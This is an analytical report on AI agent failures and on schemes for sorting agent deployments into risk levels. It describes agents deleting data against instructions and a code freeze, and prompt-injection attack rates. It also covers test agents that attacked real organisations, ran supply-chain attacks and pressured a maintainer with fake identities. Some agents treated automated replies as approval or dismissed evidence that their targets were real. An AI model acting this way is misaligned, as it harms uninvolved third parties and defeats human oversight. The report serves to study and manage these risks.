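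Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames "systemic failures" at two vendors in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (posted on X as lifeof_jer). He has an interest in blaming his suppliers, but he is right that the agent's mistake alone doesn't explain the damage. If Railway had stored the backups where the agent's call couldn't reach them, PocketOS could have restored its data. It may have recovered much of it anyway. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) claims that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, and that a full reconstruction would still take weeks. That page dates the deletion a day later than Live Science does, so its other details may also be unreliable.

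A similar accident happened earlier, in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any changes to live systems. As with Yue and PocketOS, the agent was still able to make a change that its instructions prohibited.

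This matters for statistics on supervision because Anthropic's figure that 80% of tool calls appear to have a safeguard relies on Claude's reading of the context. A model reading Yue's request could reasonably have concluded that she had to approve each deletion.

### What made the damage larger or smaller

Yue wanted only suggestions, so her agent didn't need permission to delete email. Because it had that permission, a misunderstanding led to lost email. Several of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoid this by making their agents read-only. At PocketOS, the agent used permissions that nobody had intended it to use. An agent that can search a company's files can use any password or token it finds there, so a list of the tools its owner gave it may badly understate what it can do.

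The accidents also differed in whose data was at risk. Ahmed (2026) remarks in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue's inbox may matter greatly only to her. PocketOS's database held reservations for rental businesses and their customers, most of whom had presumably never heard of Cursor.

Whether a deletion could be reversed depended more on how the data was stored than on the command used, as it had in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. Email moved to the trash can normally be recovered, but a deleted database can be recovered only if someone has kept a backup out of the agent's reach. Backups cannot undo the theft of information, because the attacker still has it. Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak flaw, but the fix would not have recovered any data already stolen through it.

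Whether a person could help depended on how fast the agent acted. Yue had time to send several messages and run to another machine, which probably saved some of her email. Nobody at PocketOS could have read and understood the command and intervened in nine seconds. Anthropic thinks experienced users of Claude Code step in only when something goes wrong, which can work for a long job of small steps but not when one fast call does all the damage.

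### What case reports and incident databases leave out

Yue's post got nearly 10 million views, and speakers discussed the incident on the main stage at Mobile World Congress, a large technology conference in Barcelona. The story spread because of her job. If a dentist's agent had trashed 200 emails, probably few people would have heard about it. Publicised failures therefore tend to be embarrassing, dramatic or easy to describe, such as a deletion that takes nine seconds. Failures that are hard to notice are less likely to be publicised. If an agent wrongly archives one invoice, it may cause a missed payment months later that nobody traces back to the agent.

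Incident databases collect such cases, but they are subject to the same selection and can add errors. The AI Incident Database's page *Summer Yue* lists a single report of the event and says the agent "attempted to delete" emails. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, describes the deletion of hundreds of emails and classifies it as harm to property. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. The event sounds like a near miss in the first database and is recorded as actual harm in the second, although both descriptions are based on the same person's account. Details also change as outlets repeat them. Windows Central, for instance, describes the Replit accident as the deletion of a company's code base, but Fortune had reported the loss of a database.

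EchoLeak would pose another problem for a researcher counting entries, because it was a serious flaw with no known victims. It belongs in the count only if the database covers harms that could have happened. Databases help researchers learn what can go wrong, but, like the AI companies' threat reports, they can't show whether it is happening more often.

Even a complete list of failures wouldn't be enough to work out how likely a failure is, because nobody knows how many times agents have tidied inboxes without incident. Suppose 100 people had lost email the way Yue did. The failure rate would be 1%, which should put most people off, if agents had done 10,000 such clean-ups, but only one in a million if they had done 100 million. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so no single company can easily count the successful runs, and users have little reason to report them. Yue mentioned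 her uneventful weeks with the toy inbox publicly only because she was explaining what later went wrong.

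## Controlled tests, and tests that reached real systems

A controlled test can supply a failure rate, which stories like Yue's can't, because testers who build their own inbox, as Wang and colleagues did, know how many times an agent has worked on it. Testers can also change one condition at a time and set tasks that nobody would risk on a live system. But the failure rate may be very different under other conditions, and in 2026 several testers discovered that they had misjudged the conditions of their own tests.

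### What average success leaves out

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this isn't enough to show whether an agent is dependable. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, which they define narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

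The measure of consistent outcomes shows why an average success rate can mislead. If *s* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2*s* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that solves every task in three of its five runs scores 0.04. Another that solves three-fifths of the tasks in every run, and the others in none, scores 1. Both succeed 60% of the time, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the second agent, while the first might fail at any task.

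Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks involving refunds and booking changes. Each model did each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

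The study found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, moderate in customer service and barely visible on the assistant tasks. Agents often failed at tasks that they had solved in another run. They handled broken tools well, but many still made mistakes when an instruction was reworded. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent with that weakness can't be relied on to ask its user for help when it should.

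The overall reliability score excludes safety, so the finding of slow progress doesn't apply to it. Recent models broke the customer service rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. They cite Kaplan and Garrick for this formula, although Kaplan and Garrick themselves warned against multiplying probability by consequence. Rabanser and colleagues do recognise the problem. They report safety separately because averaging it with the other dimensions would obscure rare, severe failures.

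The test is also too small to measure such failures. Each model attempts 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if those runs were independent and a model had no such failures, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, which would be intolerable for an agent that issues refunds all day. A language model judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unreliable.

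### How often a hijacker gets through

Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, for which a single failure rate is even less informative. An attacker who fails to hijack an inbox agent with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1% per attempt would become about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. In practice, sending the same email a hundred times may achieve nothing if the agent's defences recognise it, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than these figures. Anyone comparing published rates therefore needs to know how many tries the attacker had and whether they could adapt.

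OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test in which an attack worked only after the testers adapted it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web while logged in as its user. The testers found two security flaws that they at first considered useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

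That 50% is the success rate for a whole chain of exploits, not for prompt injection alone, and it can't be used to judge how current agents perform. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps a customer choose between the two models, but it doesn't establish whether either is safe to connect to an inbox. An attacker who can send email for free could offset a tenfold fall in the success rate by sending about ten times as many messages.

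### Agents told to attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published Stein's study of tools, also measures what agents can do for a user who wants to cause harm. It runs them on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack exercises. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on the hardest of these, a fictional research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, while Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 with the newer Astra and $429 with the older one.

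Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model completed all 12 of its runs and the older one all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical fault. Twelve successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate a little under 80%, but the test conditions matter more than the sample size. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had some automated protection but no human defenders. A setup error also let the agents start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

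### Attacks that nobody asked for

An agent doing a cybersecurity exercise has permission to attack only some systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as doing something out of scope or explicitly prohibited to reach the goal. Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI published those figures on 21 July 2026, and a week later its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems.

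AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on someone being vigilant.

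AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, and had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The agents therefore didn't escape from anything. AISI had assumed they would use the connection only for the exercise. It had listed the networks they could attack but, as OpenAI points out, hadn't explicitly told them what they could and couldn't do on the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish without going beyond the task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when given correct instructions.

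The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is hard to interpret as a failure rate because runs could influence each other. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that it had left behind. Such runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

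In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant malicious code in software that others will install. To avoid endangering anyone, they had another model simulate the whole environment, including the internet and the people on it. The tested agent received a hard security exercise, usually with a summary of many failed attempts, and appeared to have internet access. Astra's cyber classifiers were turned off.

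Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The headline is a little unfair to Astra as a description of the 29.2%, because the instructions in those runs named the networks that were in scope, which didn't include the internet, but didn't say that everything else was forbidden. Souly and colleagues added that sentence in a separate comparison, using the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer instructions evidently help a lot, but 4 attacks in 49 runs is still a lot against an explicit rule.

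In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A record of such a run could easily look as if a person had approved the attack, which is another reason to be careful with estimates of how many tool calls have a human in the loop.

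The 29.2% rate applies to scenarios that Souly and colleagues wrote to elicit this kind of behaviour. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave the possibility of a simulation as a reason to go ahead. The researchers think this may have contributed to the attacks. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one run, it miscounted the characters in a string and concluded that the string was fake.

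OpenAI's own test, which draws on the Hugging Face incident described below, ranks the two models the other way round. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the less flattering independent findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI included some in the accompanying safety report. Both results could be accurate, because OpenAI may have corrected the kind of overreach it knew about while a different kind became more common. Either way, a customer who saw only one of the two tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was generally better behaved.

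### Breaches of real organisations

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and came from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had believed the test environment was isolated, but it contained an unknown flaw.

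The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and it used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into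 third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had missed this incident, and a much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack wasn't allowed, the model attacked much less often.

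These incidents show how much a failure rate depends on what the tester counts. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic had reviewed every cyber evaluation in which it thought Claude might have obtained internet access, so the total may include runs without access, in which an agent couldn't have attacked a real company. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, with an exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The one-in-23,500 figure gives some idea of how often Anthropic's evaluations went wrong in this way, and the 80% figure gives some idea of how Mythos 5 behaves when they do.

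In late September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists the breach among incidents in which AI systems overstepped while under test, but doesn't state what task the agent had been given. Without knowing the task, we can't safely attribute the breach to a test, to training or to a customer's use, so it shouldn't count towards the failure rate for any of them. It is still evidence that an agent reached a government system.

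### From a test to ordinary use

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely to arise when users don't ask an agent to attack anything, and most users never do. AISI likewise saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Tests run with safeguards switched off probably also overstate how often the product as sold would behave this way. Anthropic checked its three main incidents against the cyber classifiers of a released model, Claude Fable 5, and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

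None of this measures the risk from an email agent. A filter for cyberattacks probably wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong messages. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. Those tests are closer to ordinary work, but a user's own files, habits and vague instructions may cause failures that the tests don't cover. Anthropic admits that its checks before release hadn't revealed problems as severe as those in the Mythos 5 incident. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

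Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might be more careful with a real company, or wrongly decide that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently had. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, found a milder version of the problem when they tried to predict how a new safeguard would affect an agent. Telling the agent about the safeguard was enough to make their predictions wrong. They suggest starting from records of an agent's actual work and rerunning only the cases in which a change would make a difference. This keeps the tasks realistic, but many companies don't have the necessary records.

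Tests of dangerous capabilities can cause harm even though no business relies on their results. They combine several things that a cautious company would avoid in a live deployment: very capable models, disabled safeguards, an instruction to attack, and long runs without supervision. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Isolation makes this combination acceptable, but if it fails, the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part. So even if many of the apparent data thefts in Anthropic's traffic were evaluations, as the company believes, they were not necessarily harmless.

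A sandbox can also reveal information to an agent that never gets out of it. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still worked out that AISI was running it, identified one of its operators, and pieced together when some of the institute's research had taken place. In the July incident, unsanctioned activity began on the 25th, three days before the security team noticed it. AISI then decided to stop granting internet access by default and to require staff to justify it for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

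## Ways of sorting agent deployments into risk levels

Companies and regulators usually have to decide how closely to supervise an agent before anyone knows how often it fails. Most sort deployments into risk levels and require stronger safeguards at higher levels. They can sort by domain, by the actions an agent takes, or by a combination of features such as its permissions and environment.

### Sorting by domain

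The most important domain-based scheme is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, because it is law. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU laws already require an independent body to check, such as many medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

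The list covers only certain uses in each area. Under employment, it includes filtering job applications. Under essential services, it includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not paying a company's invoices. A system with a listed use isn't considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible.

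None of these duties applies yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

A general-purpose agent doesn't fit this system well because classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and marketing. An agent sold for general office work usually isn't high-risk. If an employer uses it to rank job applicants, the employer can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for those developers covers risks such as losing control of a model, but it addresses the model rather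 than each customer's use of it.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme with four tiers, defined by the likely consequences of failure. Its examples are healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems in the critical tier; code deployment and managing financial accounts in the high tier; scheduling and research assistance in the moderate tier; and information retrieval in the low tier. Sorting a deployment by these examples alone can put it in the wrong tier. The same survey gives a critical severity rating to an agent that sends spam to maximise the number of email responses. A scheduling assistant that can send email could fail in that way, so its possible consequences would make it critical even though scheduling is listed as moderate.

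*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example of how stakes vary within a domain. An AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets are both military, but only the second is a high-stakes use. Stein's ratings of tools by occupation also hide such differences. The Act partly avoids this problem by listing specific uses, so an inbox agent that sorts customer complaints and one that screens applicants' emails can be assigned different risk levels.

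### Sorting by action

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, start from what an agent actually did. They want to work out what insurance for agents should cost, and they call their method trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls and messages during one task. Software sorts each call into a class such as reading, writing, messaging or deleting, and gives it an irreversibility weight between 0 and 1. It follows written rules, so no language model has to judge the call. These are some of the default weights:

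| Action | Irreversibility weight |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Writing to a file with saved earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Running a reversible shell command | 0.65 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Running a destructive shell command | 0.95 |
| Permanently deleting or wiping data | 1.00 |

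Four other factors then enter the score: the "blast radius", or how much the action could affect; how uncertain the agent is; when in the task the action happens; and attribution, which is how clearly the records would show that the agent caused the harm. For each action,

score = irreversibility × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*B* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*T* + *w*<sub>4</sub>*A*)

where *B*, *U*, *T* and *A* stand for the four factors and the weights *w* add up to 1. The weights vary by domain. Attribution makes up half of the total in finance, while blast radius counts most in coding. Irreversibility acts as a gate because it multiplies everything else. If it is zero, the action scores zero no matter how large the other factors are.

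The score for the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score of the worst actions. Another formula turns this score into a probability of loss. Xu and colleagues then use the value of the customer's assets and the insurance terms to estimate how much the insurer would have to pay.

In a worked example, an agent fixes date-handling code and updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database update scores 0.621. These scores give a 22% probability of loss and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss, mainly because it includes a charge for tail risk.

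The 22% figure depends on defining the tail as the single worst action. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues define it as the worst fifth of actions, which would be two of the ten here and would lower the probability to about 13%. The example stops the agent if the probability exceeds 15%, so under that definition the agent would not be stopped.

Still, the scheme distinguishes well between accidents that a domain label would treat alike. Moving email to the trash, as Summer Yue's agent did, would get a weight of 0.70, while deleting PocketOS's database and backups would get 1.00. The weights are also open to inspection, unlike the criteria behind Anthropic's 1-to-10 scores. A company with good backups can lower the weights, though Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest it would have to check that the backups work.

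The gate is a bigger problem because it gives every read-only action a score of zero, even when an agent reads 10,000 confidential files. Xu and colleagues argue that a read-only action can't lead to an insurance claim, which is reasonable for accidents in which an agent damages data, but not for espionage. Sending the files to an outsider might count as an external message and score highly. In EchoLeak, however, the data could leave through the assistant's answer, which a list of tool calls might not include.

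Blast radius also has little influence on the score. The formula compresses it to a value between 0.5 and 1 and gives it a weight of 0.25 for customer support work. An email to the entire address book can therefore score at most 0.10 more than an otherwise identical email to one person.

The trace score also does not capture harm that builds up from many small steps. It is based on averages, so an agent that reports 10,000 social media accounts would score about the same as one that reports a single account, if each report scored the same. The score would therefore miss the emergent misuse that Sun and colleagues describe, and probably much of the 2025 espionage campaign.

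### AURA's scores

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use many more features of the situation. AURA is a framework that companies can apply before they deploy an agent or that an agent can use to check its own actions as it works. The process has seven steps:

1. Break the agent's work into actions.
2. Have a language model identify the context of each action, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user.
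3. Choose the dimensions of risk to assess, such as privacy, consent and reversibility.
4. Score the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension in each relevant context.
5. Combine the scores into a risk profile.
6. Choose safeguards.
7. Store the result so that people can inspect or change it and the system can use it again.

To combine the scores, AURA first takes a weighted average across contexts for each dimension, and then a weighted average across dimensions:

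γ = 100 × Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *u*<sub>*d*</sub> (Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*|*d*</sub> *s*<sub>*c*,*d*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *u*<sub>*d*</sub>

Here *s* is the score for context *c* on dimension *d*, *p* is the weight of the context within that dimension, and *u* is the weight of the dimension. The result is between 0 and 100. With the sample thresholds, the system approves actions below 30 automatically, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person.

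Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate this with an agent that signs its user up to websites. Submitting a form with personal data on an untrusted site scores 58, so the agent has to confirm which email address to use and verify the user's identity before it continues. The three highest dimensions are consent at 0.80, autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. With only those three, weighted equally, the score would have been 69 and the case would have gone to a person. The outcome therefore depends on how many lower-scoring dimensions the assessor includes.

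An average can hide even the worst possible score. Suppose an action gets 1.0 for reversibility because nobody could undo it, and 0.1 on each of nine other dimensions. With equal weights, it scores 19, and the sample thresholds let it through automatically. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, which would reveal the problem, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing such outliers. But a company that applied only the thresholds would miss it. The suggested weights make that more likely, because risks specific to the action get just 10% of the total and so can never add more than 10 points.

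### Context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on where people deploy an AI system and what it can access, and does not calculate a score. Its aim is to prevent people from losing control of AI systems. Stix and colleagues chose this focus because people can decide both things now, while they think nobody yet knows which abilities would make loss of control possible or how advanced those abilities would have to be.

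Deployment context means the use and its surroundings. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and is likely to spread because of features such as complexity or lack of time. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an email connection or a way to run code. Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances. For instance, an agent with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

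The playbook advises deployers to ask whether the task requires each affordance, consider every action that affordance could make possible, and then restrict permissions to the minimum. In principle, this handles combinations of harmless actions better than scoring each action separately, although nobody could list everything an agent with a web browser might do. The playbook also calls for checks on how a failure could spread between connected systems, even when the context isn't high-stakes.

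Stix and colleagues are mostly concerned with disasters. They class the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database by Replit's agent as a "deviation", meaning it was too small and too easy to contain to count as loss of control. Their advice on permissions would still have helped Lemkin, but the playbook isn't meant to rank everyday deployments.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) is more useful for that purpose. This playbook, written with the consulting company Capgemini, asks companies to keep a written authorisation for each deployment, so the same agent needs two of them if it works in two departments. The document has seven parts:

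- the agent's identity and scope
- its operating context
- its authority and the consequential events it could cause
- the technical controls that enforce its limits
- evidence from evaluations
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- approvals and dates for renewing them

The playbook sorts the contexts in which an agent may work into three levels: inside one organisation, with other organisations on a shared platform, and across several platforms with no central authority. The deployer also lists consequential events, such as those with legal, financial or security effects, and records whether each can be reversed, who must approve it and what happens if something goes wrong. An agent starts with few permissions and gets more only if there is evidence that it works well. The deployer then assigns an overall risk tier, preferably using the categories it already has for other risks.

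One strength of this approach is that somebody has to connect each limit to a working control. The World Economic Forum requires a technical enforcement point for every limit on the agent's authority before it counts the controls as complete, and PocketOS lacked this enforcement. The levels of context are less convincing, because an inbox assistant that uses only its employer's systems would probably be at the lowest level even though it reads messages from strangers.

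### Two agents under three schemes

Suppose one AI agent reads an office worker's inbox and may send replies without asking. Another tests a client's network security by trying to break in, with the client's written consent. If it gets in, it copies some customer records as proof.

Neither agent is high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary correspondence or security testing. Testing a power company's network probably wouldn't be high-risk either, because the list's critical infrastructure section covers safety components, and the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

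Xu and colleagues' method gives the inbox assistant's email a higher action score than the break-in. Suppose the break-in is a reversible shell command with a weight of 0.65 and has the same blast radius as the database update in their worked example. Suppose also that the email affects little beyond its recipient and that the other factors have the values from that example. The break-in then scores about 0.45 and the email about 0.55. Copying the customer records scores zero because it is a form of reading.

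The order may well reverse once the calculation includes the value of the assets. Xu and colleagues assume average assets of $250,000 for a customer in financial operations and $12,000 for one in customer support. If the tester works inside a bank and the assistant answers customers' questions, the expected loss from the tester would probably be much larger. Much of that difference would come from whose systems the agents work on rather than what they do there.

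AURA's result depends on who does the scoring. These hypothetical scores use the five dimensions from the sign-up example, with equal weights:

| Dimension | Inbox assistant | Security tester |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Reversibility | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cascading effects | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Privacy | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 52 | 56 |

Both agents are in the medium band, the inbox assistant mainly because it can't unsend an email, and the tester mainly because a mistake could spread through a network. The client's written agreement lowers the tester's score. Without any consent, its consent score would be 1.0, its total would rise to 74, and AURA would refer the case to a person.

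The schemes differ because they were made to protect different people. The AI Act's list mainly protects people from harmful decisions on matters such as jobs, credit and public benefits, and neither agent makes such decisions. Xu and colleagues want to predict insurance claims. AURA includes consent, so it can distinguish an authorised tester from an intruder who runs the same commands, but an intruder has good reason to claim to be a tester. That is one argument for controls that don't rely on the user's description, such as restricted access to a model's cyber capabilities.

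For an honest tester, a greater danger is that the agent attacks someone who never agreed to a test, as agents did in several 2026 exercises. The World Economic Forum's authorisation record addresses this most directly, since it would list the networks the agent may attack, prohibit everything else and require technical controls to enforce the prohibition. The exercise that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute had no such controls on internet use.

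### Multiplying and averaging scores

Many companies rate risks with a matrix that combines categories of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. Multiplying likelihood and severity scores can produce the same error.

Suppose a scheme scores each risk by multiplying its points for likelihood by its points for damage. A likelihood below 1% gets 1 point, 1 to 10% gets 2, and anything higher gets 3. Damage below $10,000 gets 1 point, damage up to $1 million gets 2, and anything more gets 3. An inbox error with a 12% chance of costing $15,000 scores 3 × 2 = 6, while an intrusion with a 0.5% chance of costing $20 million scores 1 × 3 = 3. The inbox error gets twice the score, even though its expected loss is $1,800, less than a fiftieth of the intrusion's $100,000.

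Cox found that when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The risks of agents seem to follow this pattern, since small mistakes with email are presumably much more common than major intrusions. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

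His analysis doesn't apply directly to all the schemes here, but some of them also treat rough judgments as measurements. The irreversibility weights imply that permanently deleting data is 1.25 times as serious as sending an email, other things being equal. In AURA, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on privacy counts as much as one from 0.9 to 1.0. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by converting their scores into money, but the results are only as accurate as their estimates of the losses.

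### Who chooses the scores

Deployers can often avoid restrictions by choosing scores that keep their agents below the relevant thresholds. AURA's users can change the dimensions, weights, scores and thresholds. Under the World Economic Forum's scheme, companies classify their own agents. Even under the AI Act, much depends on the purpose the provider declares, and providers judge for themselves whether a listed use poses no significant risk.

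Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a partial remedy for banks, in which the head of the relevant business line scores an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign. This is better than leaving the decision to one person who wants to launch the product, but both signers work for the bank. An intruder's victims, or the people who receive an agent's misdirected emails, have no part in setting any of these scores.

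Narayanan and Nagaraj also designed their score so that merely giving an agent more tools can't raise its tier. Otherwise a dozen harmless search tools could make an agent look dangerous. But some tools are dangerous in combination, as in Willison's "lethal trifecta".

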